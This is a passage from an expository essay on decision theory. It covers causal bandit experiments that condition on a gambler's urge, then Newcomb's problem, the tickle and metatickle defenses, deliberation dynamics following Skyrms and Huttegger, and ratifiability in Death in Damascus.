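The algebra fails with more than two machines, because each equation then has several unknowns. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, describe a casino with four machines, where people win 20% of the time on the machine they want and 40% on one picked at random. For each machine, the equation implies that the three groups who want a different one would win on it 46.7% of the time on average. It doesn't give each group's rate, and the actual rates are 30%, 50% and 60%. "Do the opposite" also no longer identifies a single machine. A gambler who chooses at random among the three machines they don't want wins 46.7% of the time. The best policy, which wins 60% of the time, is to play the machine numbered one higher than the one they want, or the first machine if they want the last.

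To find that policy, researchers have to interrupt gamblers and note each urge before assigning a machine at random. Suppose they do this with 400 gamblers in the Paradoxical Switching casino. If the results match the true rates exactly, they are:

| Urge | Sent to machine 1 | Sent to machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 40 of 100 win | 60 of 100 win |
| Machine 2 | 30 of 100 win | 15 of 100 win |

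Each row contains the comparison that a gambler with that urge needs. Without their notes about the urges, the researchers would have only the totals, 70 wins in 200 plays on machine 1 (35%) and 75 in 200 on machine 2 (37.5%), which match the inspectors' rates. The two experiments use the same people, coin and machines, and differ only in that the researchers record each person's urge before the coin lands.

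Many statisticians had thought it impossible to observe such averages directly, because someone who has played machine 1 can't go back and play machine 2 under the same conditions. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) accept that constraint and explain why the experiment doesn't violate it. An ordinary randomized trial replaces a person's natural decision with the result of a coin flip, so the natural decision is lost. Counterfactual randomization, as they call it, replaces only the act, so the decision can still be recorded. Each gambler still plays once, and nobody learns how the same gambler would have done on both machines. But the rule needs only averages for people who share an urge, which the experiment provides.

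Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee require that someone be able to measure the natural choice while imposing a different act. The agent might measure it by introspection, or an observer might infer it from a gesture, such as a hand moving toward a lever. They count only the last intention before the act, however many times the person has changed their mind. This leaves open whether a decision to oppose the urge is itself a new inclination, a question for a later section.

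Outside a casino, the experiment may be hard to carry out. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, note that overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often impossible or unethical, so the data the rule needs may not exist. They suggest using data on whether patients follow advice, which partly reveals how patients differ and which clinics can often collect without forcing anyone's choice. But these data arrive only after the algorithm has made its recommendation, so it can't use them as it would use an urge, to decide what to recommend.

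A different problem arises once an algorithm makes all the decisions. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that people who can't act on their own preference have little incentive to state it or even think about it. For treatments that extend over time, the paper proposes letting people follow their own course at first and having the algorithm choose when to take over. Until then, their preferences are visible in what they do. A hypothetical preference that someone states on a form, knowing it won't count, may not carry the same information as an actual choice.

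### Is the urge just another context?

In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The player has to try each machine often enough to learn its payout rate, without wasting too many plays on the worse ones. One standard method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine. Before each play, it draws one rate at random from each range and chooses the machine with the highest draw. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the method plays the worse machines less often.

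Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated three versions of this method. The standard version ignores the urge. The "context" version keeps separate results for each urge. The "causal" version does too, but it starts with the records of people who played as they pleased, and it lowers the score of whichever machine currently looks worse for the player's urge.

The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. They measured regret, which here means how many fewer wins a player had than someone who could see the drink and the lights and always chose the better machine.

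| Version | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in Paradoxical Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The payout tables explain the standard version's results. In the greedy casino, it wins 30% of the time when 45% is possible, so it misses 150 wins in 1,000 rounds, and further practice wouldn't help. In Paradoxical Switching, always playing machine 2 would miss 75 wins. The additional 8.56 missed wins come from rounds in which the method was still trying machine 1.

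The context version also learns to switch. A wrong choice in the greedy casino lowers the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so its regret of 11.03 corresponds to about 37 wrong choices in 1,000 rounds. The causal version makes about three. One objection is that if a standard method can solve the problem once it is given the urge as an input, the inclination may be just another context variable and the new rule may add nothing.

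Two of the four reviewers raised versions of this objection. One wrote that if researchers can measure a player's intention beforehand, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, the standard term for a bandit problem in which the player sees some relevant facts before each choice. The same reviewer asked why the causal version had the records and the context version didn't, since the context version should do at least as well with them. The other suggested relabeling the machines as an "intuition arm" and a "counter-intuition arm", after which an ordinary learner would soon find that the counter-intuition arm pays more.

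Some reviewers were less doubtful. One thought that the hidden factors would have been hard to see or handle without causal reasoning. Another thought that the causal theory was standard but that its application to bandits seemed new, and called the paper "an important bridge" between the two fields.

In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl conceded the main point, that contextual bandit methods work if they treat the intention as a context. They described this as the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for separating the intended act from the executed one, which earlier work on bandits had not done, and for using that distinction to learn from records of other people's free choices.

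The second claim is more substantial. Past gamblers' urges can be inferred from a file that lists only their machines and winnings, because people who played as they pleased played the machine they wanted. Other unrecorded facts, such as their ages, can't be recovered this way. A learner can therefore enter every past win on machine 1 as "wanted machine 1, played machine 1". This assumes that the earlier gamblers resemble the present one, and that a person who wins after choosing a machine would also have won if an experimenter had sent them to it. With two machines, the learner can then calculate the remaining payouts from the inspectors' report before playing a round.

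Forney and colleagues developed this idea further in a casino with four machines. A learner that used the records of free play had an average regret of 65.04 over 3,000 rounds. One that also used the randomized results, and the equations connecting those results to the payouts for each urge, had an average regret of 42.23. The causal reasoning helped combine the different kinds of data.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee have since given another reply to the objection. They argue that a context such as age stays the same whether a person acts freely or an experimenter assigns the act. An intended act is the person's natural choice, and ordinary randomization discards it, so a learner that only randomizes could never use the urge as a context. This is a good reason to design experiments differently, but it doesn't show that the urge needs special treatment once someone has recorded it. Forney and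 colleagues themselves call the rule "equivalently an interventional quantity", meaning that a researcher can estimate it with an ordinary randomized experiment within each group of people who share an urge.

The first reviewer was right about both the rule for choosing and the simulation. The difference between 11.03 and 0.94 measures the value of a head start and a handicap, and both versions end up opposing the urge. But a context-based learner that used the records properly would have adopted the causal step the paper recommends.

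Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl warn that not every variable can legitimately serve as a context, and that telling which ones can requires knowledge of how the data arose. For example, both machines look excellent among gamblers who leave the casino smiling, because winning made them smile. The urge avoids this problem because it comes before the act and the outcome.

If the urge carries no information, a learner that groups its results by urge learns more slowly, because it has split them unnecessarily. For the algorithm that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee analyze, the guaranteed upper limit on regret rises by a factor equal to the square root of the number of machines, or about 1.4 when there are two. That seems acceptable, since the limit still guarantees that regret per round becomes negligible over a long run. In the greedy casino, by contrast, a learner that ignores the urge loses an average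 of 0.15 wins per round for as long as it plays.

### When the sensors respond to the final choice

Opposing the urge works because the casino reacts to the gambler's state and not to their final choice. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee stipulate that gamblers are drunk or sober before they arrive, and that the lights are already on or off. By the time someone feels the urge, the chance of winning on each machine is fixed, and switching machines doesn't change those chances.

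Suppose the owners replace their sensors with ones that wait until a person pulls a lever and then pay out 15% of the time. An observer on the casino floor would see no change, since people would still win 15% of the time on either machine. But gamblers who opposed their urges would also win 15% of the time, and so would those whom the inspectors assigned at random, so the inspectors would find that the casino was breaking the law. In this version, no hidden factor connects the choice to the outcome, so the urge provides no useful information.

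A camera that *predicts* the final choice would cause more trouble. By watching how people deliberate, it could foresee which machine they will choose, even if they talk themselves out of their first urge. Before they sit down, it would set that machine to pay 15% of the time and the other to pay 45%. It couldn't predict a coin flip, so when a coin was going to decide, it would set the machines based only on the person's urge.

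Every test described so far gives the same results as in the original greedy casino. People who play as they please win 15% of the time, and the inspectors' recruits win 30%. When researchers interrupt gamblers and randomize within each urge, those assigned to the machine they wanted win 15% of the time, and those assigned to the other win 45%. The intent-conditioned rule therefore recommends switching. But a gambler who thinks it over and switches will win only 15% of the time, because the camera has already predicted the switch, and switching back doesn't help because the camera will have predicted that too.

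The experiment gives correct averages for people whose machine is chosen by a coin flip. Those averages don't apply to people who choose by reasoning, because whatever the camera detects in their reasoning also influences what they do. This influence is the extra arrow that bypasses the inclination, and the experiment removes it by letting the coin decide. A gambler in this casino who follows a coin flip will win 30% of the time, twice as often as one who deliberates.

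## Newcomb's problem: can deliberation remove the correlation?

Newcomb's problem, a famous problem in philosophy, resembles the case of the casino camera that foresees a gambler's final choice. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with a good record has already guessed what the player will do, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that the player would take that box alone.

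William Newcomb, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its history of causal decision theory there. The payoffs are:

| | Opaque box is empty | Opaque box holds the million |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

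Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in either column, which decision theorists call dominance. The player can no longer change what is in the opaque box, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

For EDT, Huttegger works through a predictor who is right nine times in ten. The million is then in the box with probability 0.9 if the player takes one box and 0.1 if the player takes both:

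V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favored both boxes and 31% favored one.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever

1,000,000 × P(million | one box) > 1,000 + 1,000,000 × P(million | both boxes)

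which means whenever the gap between the two probabilities is above 0.001. A predictor who is equally reliable about both acts passes that mark by being right 50.05% of the time. Jeffrey, in *Chapter 4: Decision*, calls the usual emphasis on a high correlation "a red herring" for this reason. Khan gives the general formula for the threshold, c/(a − b), where c is the sure prize and a and b are what the opaque box is worth when full and when empty.

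The smoker in the earlier example would smoke as long as the corresponding gap stayed below 0.133. The limit here is more than a hundred times lower. A player who starts with a gap of 0.8 has to shrink it to 1/800 of its size before EDT recommends taking both boxes, so self-knowledge that removes most of the correlation is not enough.

### Reading inclinations and foreseeing acts

Whether noticing an inclination removes the correlation between choice and prediction depends on how the predictor works. Suppose 1,000 people play. Half are inclined to take one box and half to take both, and one person in ten overrides the inclination. One possible predictor is a scanner that detects each player's inclination perfectly but nothing else. Another is a forecaster that predicts the final choice, including any override, with 90% accuracy whatever the player's inclination. The table shows how many players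 have a million in the opaque box with each predictor.

| Inclination and final act | Players | Million present with the scanner | Million present with the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to one box, takes one | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Inclined to one box, takes both | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Inclined to both, takes one | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Inclined to both, takes both | 450 | 0 | 45 |

With either predictor, 450 of the 500 people who take one box find the million, as do 50 of the 500 who take both. Anyone who knows only these totals will calculate the same expected payoffs as Huttegger, 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both.

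If the predictor is the scanner, a player who notices an inclination to take one box knows that the million is there and can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. A player who notices an inclination to take both knows that the opaque box is empty and can have nothing or $1,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. The tickle defense is most successful here, and it would work equally well if the scanner sometimes misread people, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to who would override their inclination.

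If the predictor is the forecaster, EDT still values taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000 after the player notices the inclination. Among players inclined to take one box, 405 of the 450 who do so find the million (90%), compared with 5 of the 50 who override the inclination and take both (10%). The percentages for each choice are the same among players inclined to take both. The correlation remains because the forecaster has detected something about these players that leads them to follow or override the inclination. The diagram shows this as the arrow that bypasses the inclination.

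The intent-conditioned rule recommends taking both boxes with either predictor, because every player, whatever their inclination, would get $1,000 more by doing so. With the forecaster, 410 of the 500 players inclined to take one box have $1 million waiting. Those 500 would average $820,000 if an experimenter made them all take one box, and $821,000 if the experimenter made them all take both. For the 500 inclined to take both, the averages are $180,000 and $181,000. So the rule agrees with EDT about the scanner, once the player has noticed the inclination, but disagrees by a wide margin about the forecaster.

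### Jeffrey's urn

Defenders of the metatickle think that EDT can recommend taking both boxes against the forecaster too. In their view, the player's first inclination was too crude a summary of their state of mind. If whatever the forecaster detected affects the choice only through the player's beliefs and desires, as Eells assumed of the lesion, then a player who knows all their own beliefs and desires will learn nothing more about it from the act.

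In the early 1980s, Jeffrey proposed a version of the tickle defense that doesn't rely on a common cause. People act on the beliefs and desires they have when they finish deliberating. At first, taking one box would be good evidence that it contains a million. By the end, the player has almost decided, and so already knows nearly everything they could learn about the box from the act itself. If an evidential reasoner waits until then to compare the options, the comparison should favor taking both boxes.

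Jeffrey later built a small model in which this happens. The player's choice and the predictor's guess are separate draws from one urn, whose tickets say "1" or "2" in an unknown proportion. The player initially considers every proportion equally likely. Drawing a "1" suggests that the urn has many 1s, which makes it more likely that the predictor also drew a "1". The probability that the million is there is therefore 2/3 if the player takes one box and 1/3 if the player takes both.

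As the player becomes surer of what the urn contains, they learn less about it from a single ticket. Someone who is 99% sure of drawing a "1" gives the million a probability of 100/101 if they take one box and 99/101 if they take both. The gap has shrunk from a third to about a hundredth, though the two draws still come from the same urn.

In Jeffrey's model, confidence grows with time, and the gap after t ticks is 1/(t + 3), which falls to 0.001 at t = 997. At a thousand ticks per minute, the player comes to prefer both boxes after thinking for about a minute. This happens whichever ticket the player has come to expect, even a "1".

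### Skyrms's deliberator gets stuck

The clock in the urn model makes the player surer and surer, but it doesn't say why a reasoner would become surer of one act than the other. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studied deliberation as a process in time, supplied a reason in the 1980s. The player's probability of taking both boxes rises while that act has the higher current value, falls while it has the lower value, and stays put when the values are equal. In symbols,

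dP(both)/dt has the same sign as V(both) − V(one)

Huttegger calls this Skyrms's law of motion. It suits players who expect to choose whatever looks best at the end and who treat current values as their best estimates of the final values.

If the conditional probabilities stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, the law would carry almost every player to certainty about taking one box. Skyrms instead granted Eells and Jeffrey the fading correlation they wanted. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends continuously on P(both) and shrinks to zero as the player approaches certainty about either act. Jeffrey's urn behaves in just this way, so it can provide the figures:

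| Probability of taking both boxes | Chance of the million if one box | Chance of the million if both | Lead of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | $332,333 |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 81.8% | $89,909 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 98.0% | $8,901 |
| 1 in 999 | 99.9% | 99.8% | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.98% | −$900 |

To a player who starts out undecided, taking one box looks much better, so the player leans toward it. The lean makes the act less informative, which shrinks the advantage of taking one box but doesn't eliminate it until the probability of taking both boxes has dropped to 1 in 999. At that point the two acts tie and the player stops adjusting. The tie is stable because a further drop would make taking both boxes look better and push the probability back up, while a rise would make taking one box look better and bring it back down. At the tie the player is, as Skyrms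 put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts" about taking one box.

Certainty about taking both boxes is also a stable resting point, but with these figures a player reaches it only by starting out more than 998/999 (about 99.9%) sure of taking both. Players who start out less sure drift to the tie.

This is a serious problem for the metatickle defense, because it arises even after Skyrms has accepted the defense's main assumption. Eells and Jeffrey asked what an evidential reasoner would choose at the end of deliberation, when they supposed the act gives no new evidence about the prediction. Skyrms asked whether the reasoner would ever reach that point. At the tie, EDT permits either act, and the player is overwhelmingly likely to take one box, which CDT forbids.

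Eells responded in 1984 by dropping the law of motion but keeping the vanishing gap. People often feel some urgency to decide, and they avoid staying undecided as time passes. Eells argued that a player who does this will get past the tie and take both boxes.

Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT. The defense was meant to show that evidential reasoning reaches the causal answer with little or no alteration. A tendency to hurry or procrastinate does not appear in the player's probabilities or in the values of the outcomes, so adding it produces a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would favor taking both boxes. In the urn example, a player at the tie is already 99.9% sure of taking one box and could end the indecision fastest by taking it. Eells could reply that both boxes will look better again as soon as the player settles on one, but this same effect keeps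 Skyrms's player at the tie.

### Huttegger's second process

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and changes the other assumption. Skyrms tied the fading of the correlation to the player's confidence about what they will do, so the correlation can stop fading when that confidence stops growing. For Huttegger, the correlation should weaken as the player learns about their own beliefs and desires, which can happen while they remain undecided.

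The new model therefore has three quantities that change over time: P(both), P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes). The law of motion governs the first, and a second process, the independence dynamics, governs the other two. The higher of these two falls and the lower rises until they meet, and then they stay equal. Huttegger calls the set of states in which they are equal the Eells-Jeffrey manifold. In any of these states, the act is no evidence about whether the million is there.

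Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with every round of reflection. Taking one box leads by $799,000 at the start and by $24,000 after five rounds, and the player leans further toward it throughout. After nine rounds the lead is $563. After ten, the gap has fallen to 0.00078 and taking both boxes leads by $219, so the player starts leaning toward both boxes. From then on, that lead grows toward $1,000 and the player's probability of taking both boxes approaches 1.

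The two acts become equal in value between the ninth and tenth rounds. Skyrms's player would stop there, because equal values give no reason to change the probability of either act. Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop thinking then, since the act is still evidence about the box and there may be more to learn. The smallest amount of further learning breaks the tie in favor of taking both boxes, so even if deliberation paused at the tie, the pause would be fragile in a way that Skyrms's resting point is not.

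The speed of the halving doesn't affect where the player ends up, although it does affect how long the player favors one box. Someone who has to choose after five rounds will take it. Khan explains why the destination is so secure. The states in which the two acts have equal value are those in which the gap is exactly 0.001, and the states of independence are those in which it is zero. A player who begins with a larger gap has to cross the 0.001 line before reaching independence, whatever route they take, and beyond that line both boxes are always ahead. (This guarantee fails in unstable decisions such as Death in Damascus, the subject of the next section.)

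The argument for taking both boxes relies largely on dominance. Once the act is no longer evidence about what the opaque box contains, taking both is better because it pays $1,000 more whatever is inside. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a case without dominance. A filmgoer wants popcorn but is almost sure that the vendor has sold out. The cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is some to buy, and this filmgoer is very suggestible. Going to the lobby would therefore be an excellent sign that there is popcorn. But a wasted trip would be very bad, so someone almost sure that there is none should stay put.

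EDT favors going from the start. As the filmgoer becomes surer of going, they also become surer that there is popcorn. Suppose, as Eells would have it, that the correlation fades during deliberation. The filmgoer ends up almost certain of popcorn whether they go or not, and still goes. A CDT agent with these final beliefs would also go, so the two theories agree. But the filmgoer believes there is popcorn only because they deliberated about whether to fetch it. Eells denied that this was a real counterexample. If it is one, independence at the end of deliberation can make the two theories agree without making either of them right.

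Newcomb's problem has a milder form of the same difficulty, because it isn't obvious what the player should end up believing about the million. In the simplest version of Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities always add up to one, so they meet at 0.5, and the player takes both boxes believing there is an even chance that the million is there. Huttegger calls the even chance an artifact of the simplification. When the two probabilities vary separately, they can meet at other values, and with one further assumption the player ends up certain that the opaque box is empty. Khan points out that these differences affect how lucky the player feels, but not which boxes they take.

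### Acting with integrity

This depends on the second process finishing, or nearly finishing, and Huttegger does not claim that it always does. A player might believe that the predictor knows more about how they make decisions than they can learn by reflection. Huttegger sees nothing obviously irrational in this belief. Reflection will then remove only part of the correlation, and if more than 0.001 remains, a player who follows EDT takes one box.

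Huttegger says that people act with integrity if their choice rests only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they regard as correct. A player who has learned everything about their own attitudes, and still treats the act as evidence about the box, must think that something else is helping to produce the act. They regard themselves partly as an observer would. Huttegger concludes that the two theories agree in the most natural setting for a decision theory, where people act with integrity, and conflict only for those who expect not to be fully effective as agents. A causal reasoner can be in the same position, and takes both boxes anyway, but can't believe that their reasons alone produced the choice.

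Huttegger compares this with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's bolder thesis that a choice someone is making now gives that person no evidence about the past. It can still be evidence for onlookers, or for the same person later. Since the predictor filled the box in the past, the thesis would make the gap zero before any deliberation, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

Ramsey's thesis is hard to test against a player's own experience. Someone who always takes both boxes and expects to find the opaque one empty will be right about nine times in ten, but they never test their beliefs about taking one box because they never do it. They do know that 450 of the 500 people who took one box found a million in it. Under Ramsey's thesis, they must set that figure aside in their own case while accepting it in everyone else's, and a one-boxer will ask what entitles them to do so. Huttegger's more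 modest answer is that they are entitled to do so when their own reasons fully account for what they do.

An older dispute bears on whether it is fair to set aside everyone else. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses an example by Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners who think alike each decide whether to confess. Either may slip and do the opposite of what they decided, and when one slips in a given direction, the other tends to slip the same way. Because the slips don't come from beliefs or desires, each prisoner can know their own beliefs and desires perfectly and still learn something about the other from their own action. Eells and Elliott Sober replied that to the extent that slips work like this, the prisoners shouldn't apply standards of rational choice to their situation.

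Armendt rejects the reply. If the slips made one act inevitable, deliberating would be pointless. Otherwise the agent still has a real choice to make, and a theory of choice ought to get it right. Even if deliberating becomes less worthwhile as slips become more of a problem, EDT still goes wrong in cases where deliberating remains quite worthwhile.

The same objection applies to integrity, and the 0.001 threshold makes it stronger. Suppose a player's mood slightly influences their choice, and a predictor who can detect only the mood is right 51% of the time among people with the same beliefs and desires. The gap is 0.02, and EDT favors taking one box by $19,000. By Huttegger's definition this player does not act with integrity, but surely most people are like this on most days. They deliberate, and their choices depend mostly on their reasons and slightly on something else. They are less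 than fully effective agents, but they still face Newcomb's problem.

### A very good predictor

The model is harder to defend when the predictor is almost always right. In the simplest version, the player starts out thinking that the predictor has a 90% chance of being right. By the end of deliberation, when both conditional probabilities are 0.5, the player thinks the chance is 50%. The player's estimate has fallen solely because they thought about their own beliefs and desires, without learning anything new about the predictor.

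The version in which the player ends up certain that the box is empty avoids this result, because such a player takes both boxes and believes that the predictor foresaw it. But they also believe that the box would be empty if they took it alone, in which case the predictor would be wrong. So they trust the predictor only about the act they are going to perform. A one-boxer will say that the model ignores the predictor's record with players who take one box.

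Skyrms (1990) proves a result in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that turns this worry into a contradiction when the predictor is infallible. If the player starts out certain that the predictor is right, the combinations "both boxes and a million" and "one box and nothing" have probability zero. If deliberation raised those probabilities, the player would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. A bettor could get from the player, for nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if the predictor is wrong, and sell it back once the player thought it was worth something.

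So the zeros have to stay for as long as the player is undecided. Until then, the million has a probability of 1 given one box and 0 given both, and EDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Huttegger's second process can't begin without raising one of the zeros. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous form of deliberation can bring the two theories into agreement from every starting point. Skyrms also notes that the argument may not be decisive, because someone could deny that a suitably rational player would ever start with such beliefs. Jeffrey reaches the same conclusion with an urn that holds only one kind of ticket. Taking one box then stays preferable up to the moment of decision, but Jeffrey finds it very hard to accept such an urn as a real possibility.

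With a fallible predictor, there are no zero probabilities to preserve. But Skyrms relies on a related principle, that a coherent person's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, and this is awkward for the model. A player who knew that Huttegger's process always ends with taking both boxes would have to be certain of taking both before starting, and would have nothing to deliberate about. Huttegger's player must therefore not know where the process leads. This is true of most people who are thinking something through, but it is a surprising limitation in an ideally self-aware reasoner.

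This does not yet show that the appeal to integrity begs the question. The test for that should be a predictor who exploits no hidden factor. This predictor knows the player's beliefs, desires and decision rule exactly, and works out in advance what they lead to. The player acts with integrity by Huttegger's definition, since their reasons alone produce the choice, and the predictor is excellent because those reasons produce it so reliably.

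A player who knew these attitudes completely, and worked out their consequences, would face the same difficulty as Eells's agent. They would know what they were going to do, so the probability of the million given the other act would be undefined. There would then be no gap, but only because it could no longer be calculated. Skyrms makes this point about the moment of decision in general. The chosen act then has the same value in both theories, and its rivals have no defined evidential value.

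Just before that moment, the gap is well defined, and its size depends on what the player is still unsure about. If they know how their reasoning will come out and wonder only whether their hand will slip, the gap is zero, because the predictor knows nothing about slips and taking one box by accident would be no evidence of a million. If there is one more argument that the predictor has thought through and the player hasn't, taking one box would be excellent evidence of a million, and the gap may be close to 1. The player's reasons alone produce the choice in both cases, so integrity does not decide between them.

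Huttegger's result is therefore conditional. If reflection brings the gap below 0.001 while the player can still choose, EDT recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger openly allows for cases in which this condition fails. The conditional claim does not beg the question, but claiming that everyone who acts with integrity meets the condition would. If the predictor follows the player's reasoning to its conclusion, the gap is guaranteed to close only once the reasoning is over, and an evidential reasoner will have favored taking one box throughout.

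Jeffrey eventually gave up looking for the right answer and questioned whether Newcomb's problem is a decision at all. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each outcome given each act stays fixed while the player's probabilities for the acts change. As Jeffrey reads it, Newcomb's problem fixes too many probabilities to allow this. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both, and that 90% of the people for whom the predictor leaves the box empty take both. These figures are consistent only if the player has exactly a 50% chance of taking both boxes. Deliberation can't change that chance without changing at least one of the 90% figures.

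On this view, the player is already committed to one of the options but doesn't know which. That may be true of a smoker who has "quit" many times, and Jeffrey finds that example easy to believe. It is harder to accept about two boxes on a table. As Jeffrey admits, the player can surely reach out and take one or both, and this is what makes the problem so bizarre.

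## Death in Damascus: options that look worse once chosen

Newcomb's problem is easy for an agent who follows CDT. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, so becoming sure of taking both gives the agent no reason to reconsider. Death in Damascus is harder because neither option is better in every state of the world, and each looks worse the surer the agent is of choosing it.

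Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took the case from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of the story back to the ninth century or earlier.

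In the decision-problem version of the story, Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. A person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in. The man knows all this, and nothing he does now can change the entry.

In Khan's version the traveler is a woman named Tereza. Surviving is worth 10 points to her, dying is worth 0, and the journey subtracts 1 point.

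| Tereza's choice | If Death goes to Damascus | If Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 10 |
| Fleeing | 9 | −1 |

Suppose that Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, whichever city she chooses.

### Why EDT stays and CDT can't settle

For an agent who follows EDT, the calculation is short:

V(stay) = 0 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

V(flee) = 9 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.99 = −0.9

Tereza will almost certainly die in either city, so she has reason to stay and save the fare. Staying scores exactly one point higher than leaving however reliable Death's predictions are, provided they are equally reliable for both choices.

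CDT's recommendation depends on d, her probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10d and fleeing is worth 9 × (1 − d) − d, or 9 − 10d. These are equal when d is 0.45, so according to CDT she should flee if d is lower and stay if it is higher.

But d depends on what she expects to do, so each choice gives her evidence that she should have made the other one. If she is sure she will stay, d is 0.01, and fleeing beats staying 8.9 to 0.1. If she is sure she will flee, d is 0.99, and staying beats fleeing 9.9 to −0.9.

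The philosopher Reed Richter argued that asymmetric cases like this one count in favor of EDT, because even a small reason to prefer Damascus ought to break the tie. Causal theorists find EDT's answer strange. If Tereza is sure she will stay in Damascus, she believes that Aleppo is almost certainly safe and that going there would lose her one point, yet she stays. Her defense is that if she went, she would no longer believe that Aleppo was safe.

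### Ratifiable decisions

The problem with both of her options is that neither is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, in a passage Sobel quotes, Jeffrey calls an option ratifiable if and only if "on the hypothesis that that option will finally be chosen" it is at least as desirable as every alternative. Jeffrey also put the idea as advice: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

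The hypothesis concerns a final decision, which is not the same thing as the act. Someone might decide to confess to a crime and have a stroke before saying a word, or decide to keep quiet and talk under the influence of a drug. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip of this kind, because then the first decision wasn't final. Following Sobel's notation, write a* for the final decision to do a. Option a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

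V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*)

The right side is the value b would have for someone who had finally decided on a and then did b anyway. Its probabilities for the states are conditional on both the decision and the act:

V(b | a*) = D(S1 & b) × P(S1 | b, a*) + D(S2 & b) × P(S2 | b, a*)

Jeffrey wanted a decision theory without causal notions, but agreed with causal theorists that a player should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ratifiability seemed to make this possible. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten and foresees decisions but not slips. If the player has finally decided to take one box, the million is there with probability 0.9 whatever the player's hand then does. Taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so taking one box isn't ratifiable. If the player has finally decided to take both, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000, so taking both is ratifiable.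 The decision plays the same role here as the craving did for the smoker. Once it is fixed, the act gives no further evidence about whether the million is there, and the formula uses only conditional probabilities.

In Damascus, the same test rejects both options. As long as slips have nothing to do with Death's book, the values are:

| Final decision | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
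| To stay | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| To flee | 9.9 | −0.9 |

These are the same figures that created a difficulty for the CDT agent. An evidentialist who adopts the ratifiability test agrees with the causal theorist about Newcomb's problem but faces the same difficulty in Death in Damascus.

Philosophers disagree about how bad it is for a decision problem to have no ratifiable option. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, regards such problems as pathological and is content for CDT to recommend nothing in them. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no decision will be ratifiable may as well ignore the requirement and take whatever currently looks best, expecting to regret it. Schwarz treats ratifiability as part of CDT and objects to calling a theory without it "orthodox". Such a theory would allow people to choose an act while knowing that another was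 sure to be better, and Schwarz knows of nobody who has defended that.

### Why Jeffrey gave it up

Jeffrey defended ratifiability in 1981 and had lost faith in it by 1983. According to Sobel, the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* shows signs of a late change. In its preface, Jeffrey writes that the new rule gives the right solution in many troublesome cases but, "alas! not all".

Jeffrey changed his mind because of van Fraassen's example of two like-minded prisoners whose slips tend to match. Each prisoner gets four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Jeffrey had no doubt that each should confess, since confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does.

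When the prisoners' slips in carrying out their decisions are unrelated, the ratifiability test also favors confessing. A prisoner who has finally decided to confess expects the other to confess too, and would get ten years instead of four by slipping into silence, so confessing is ratifiable. Silence isn't, because a prisoner who has finally decided on it expects the other to stay silent too, and would go free by slipping into a confession.

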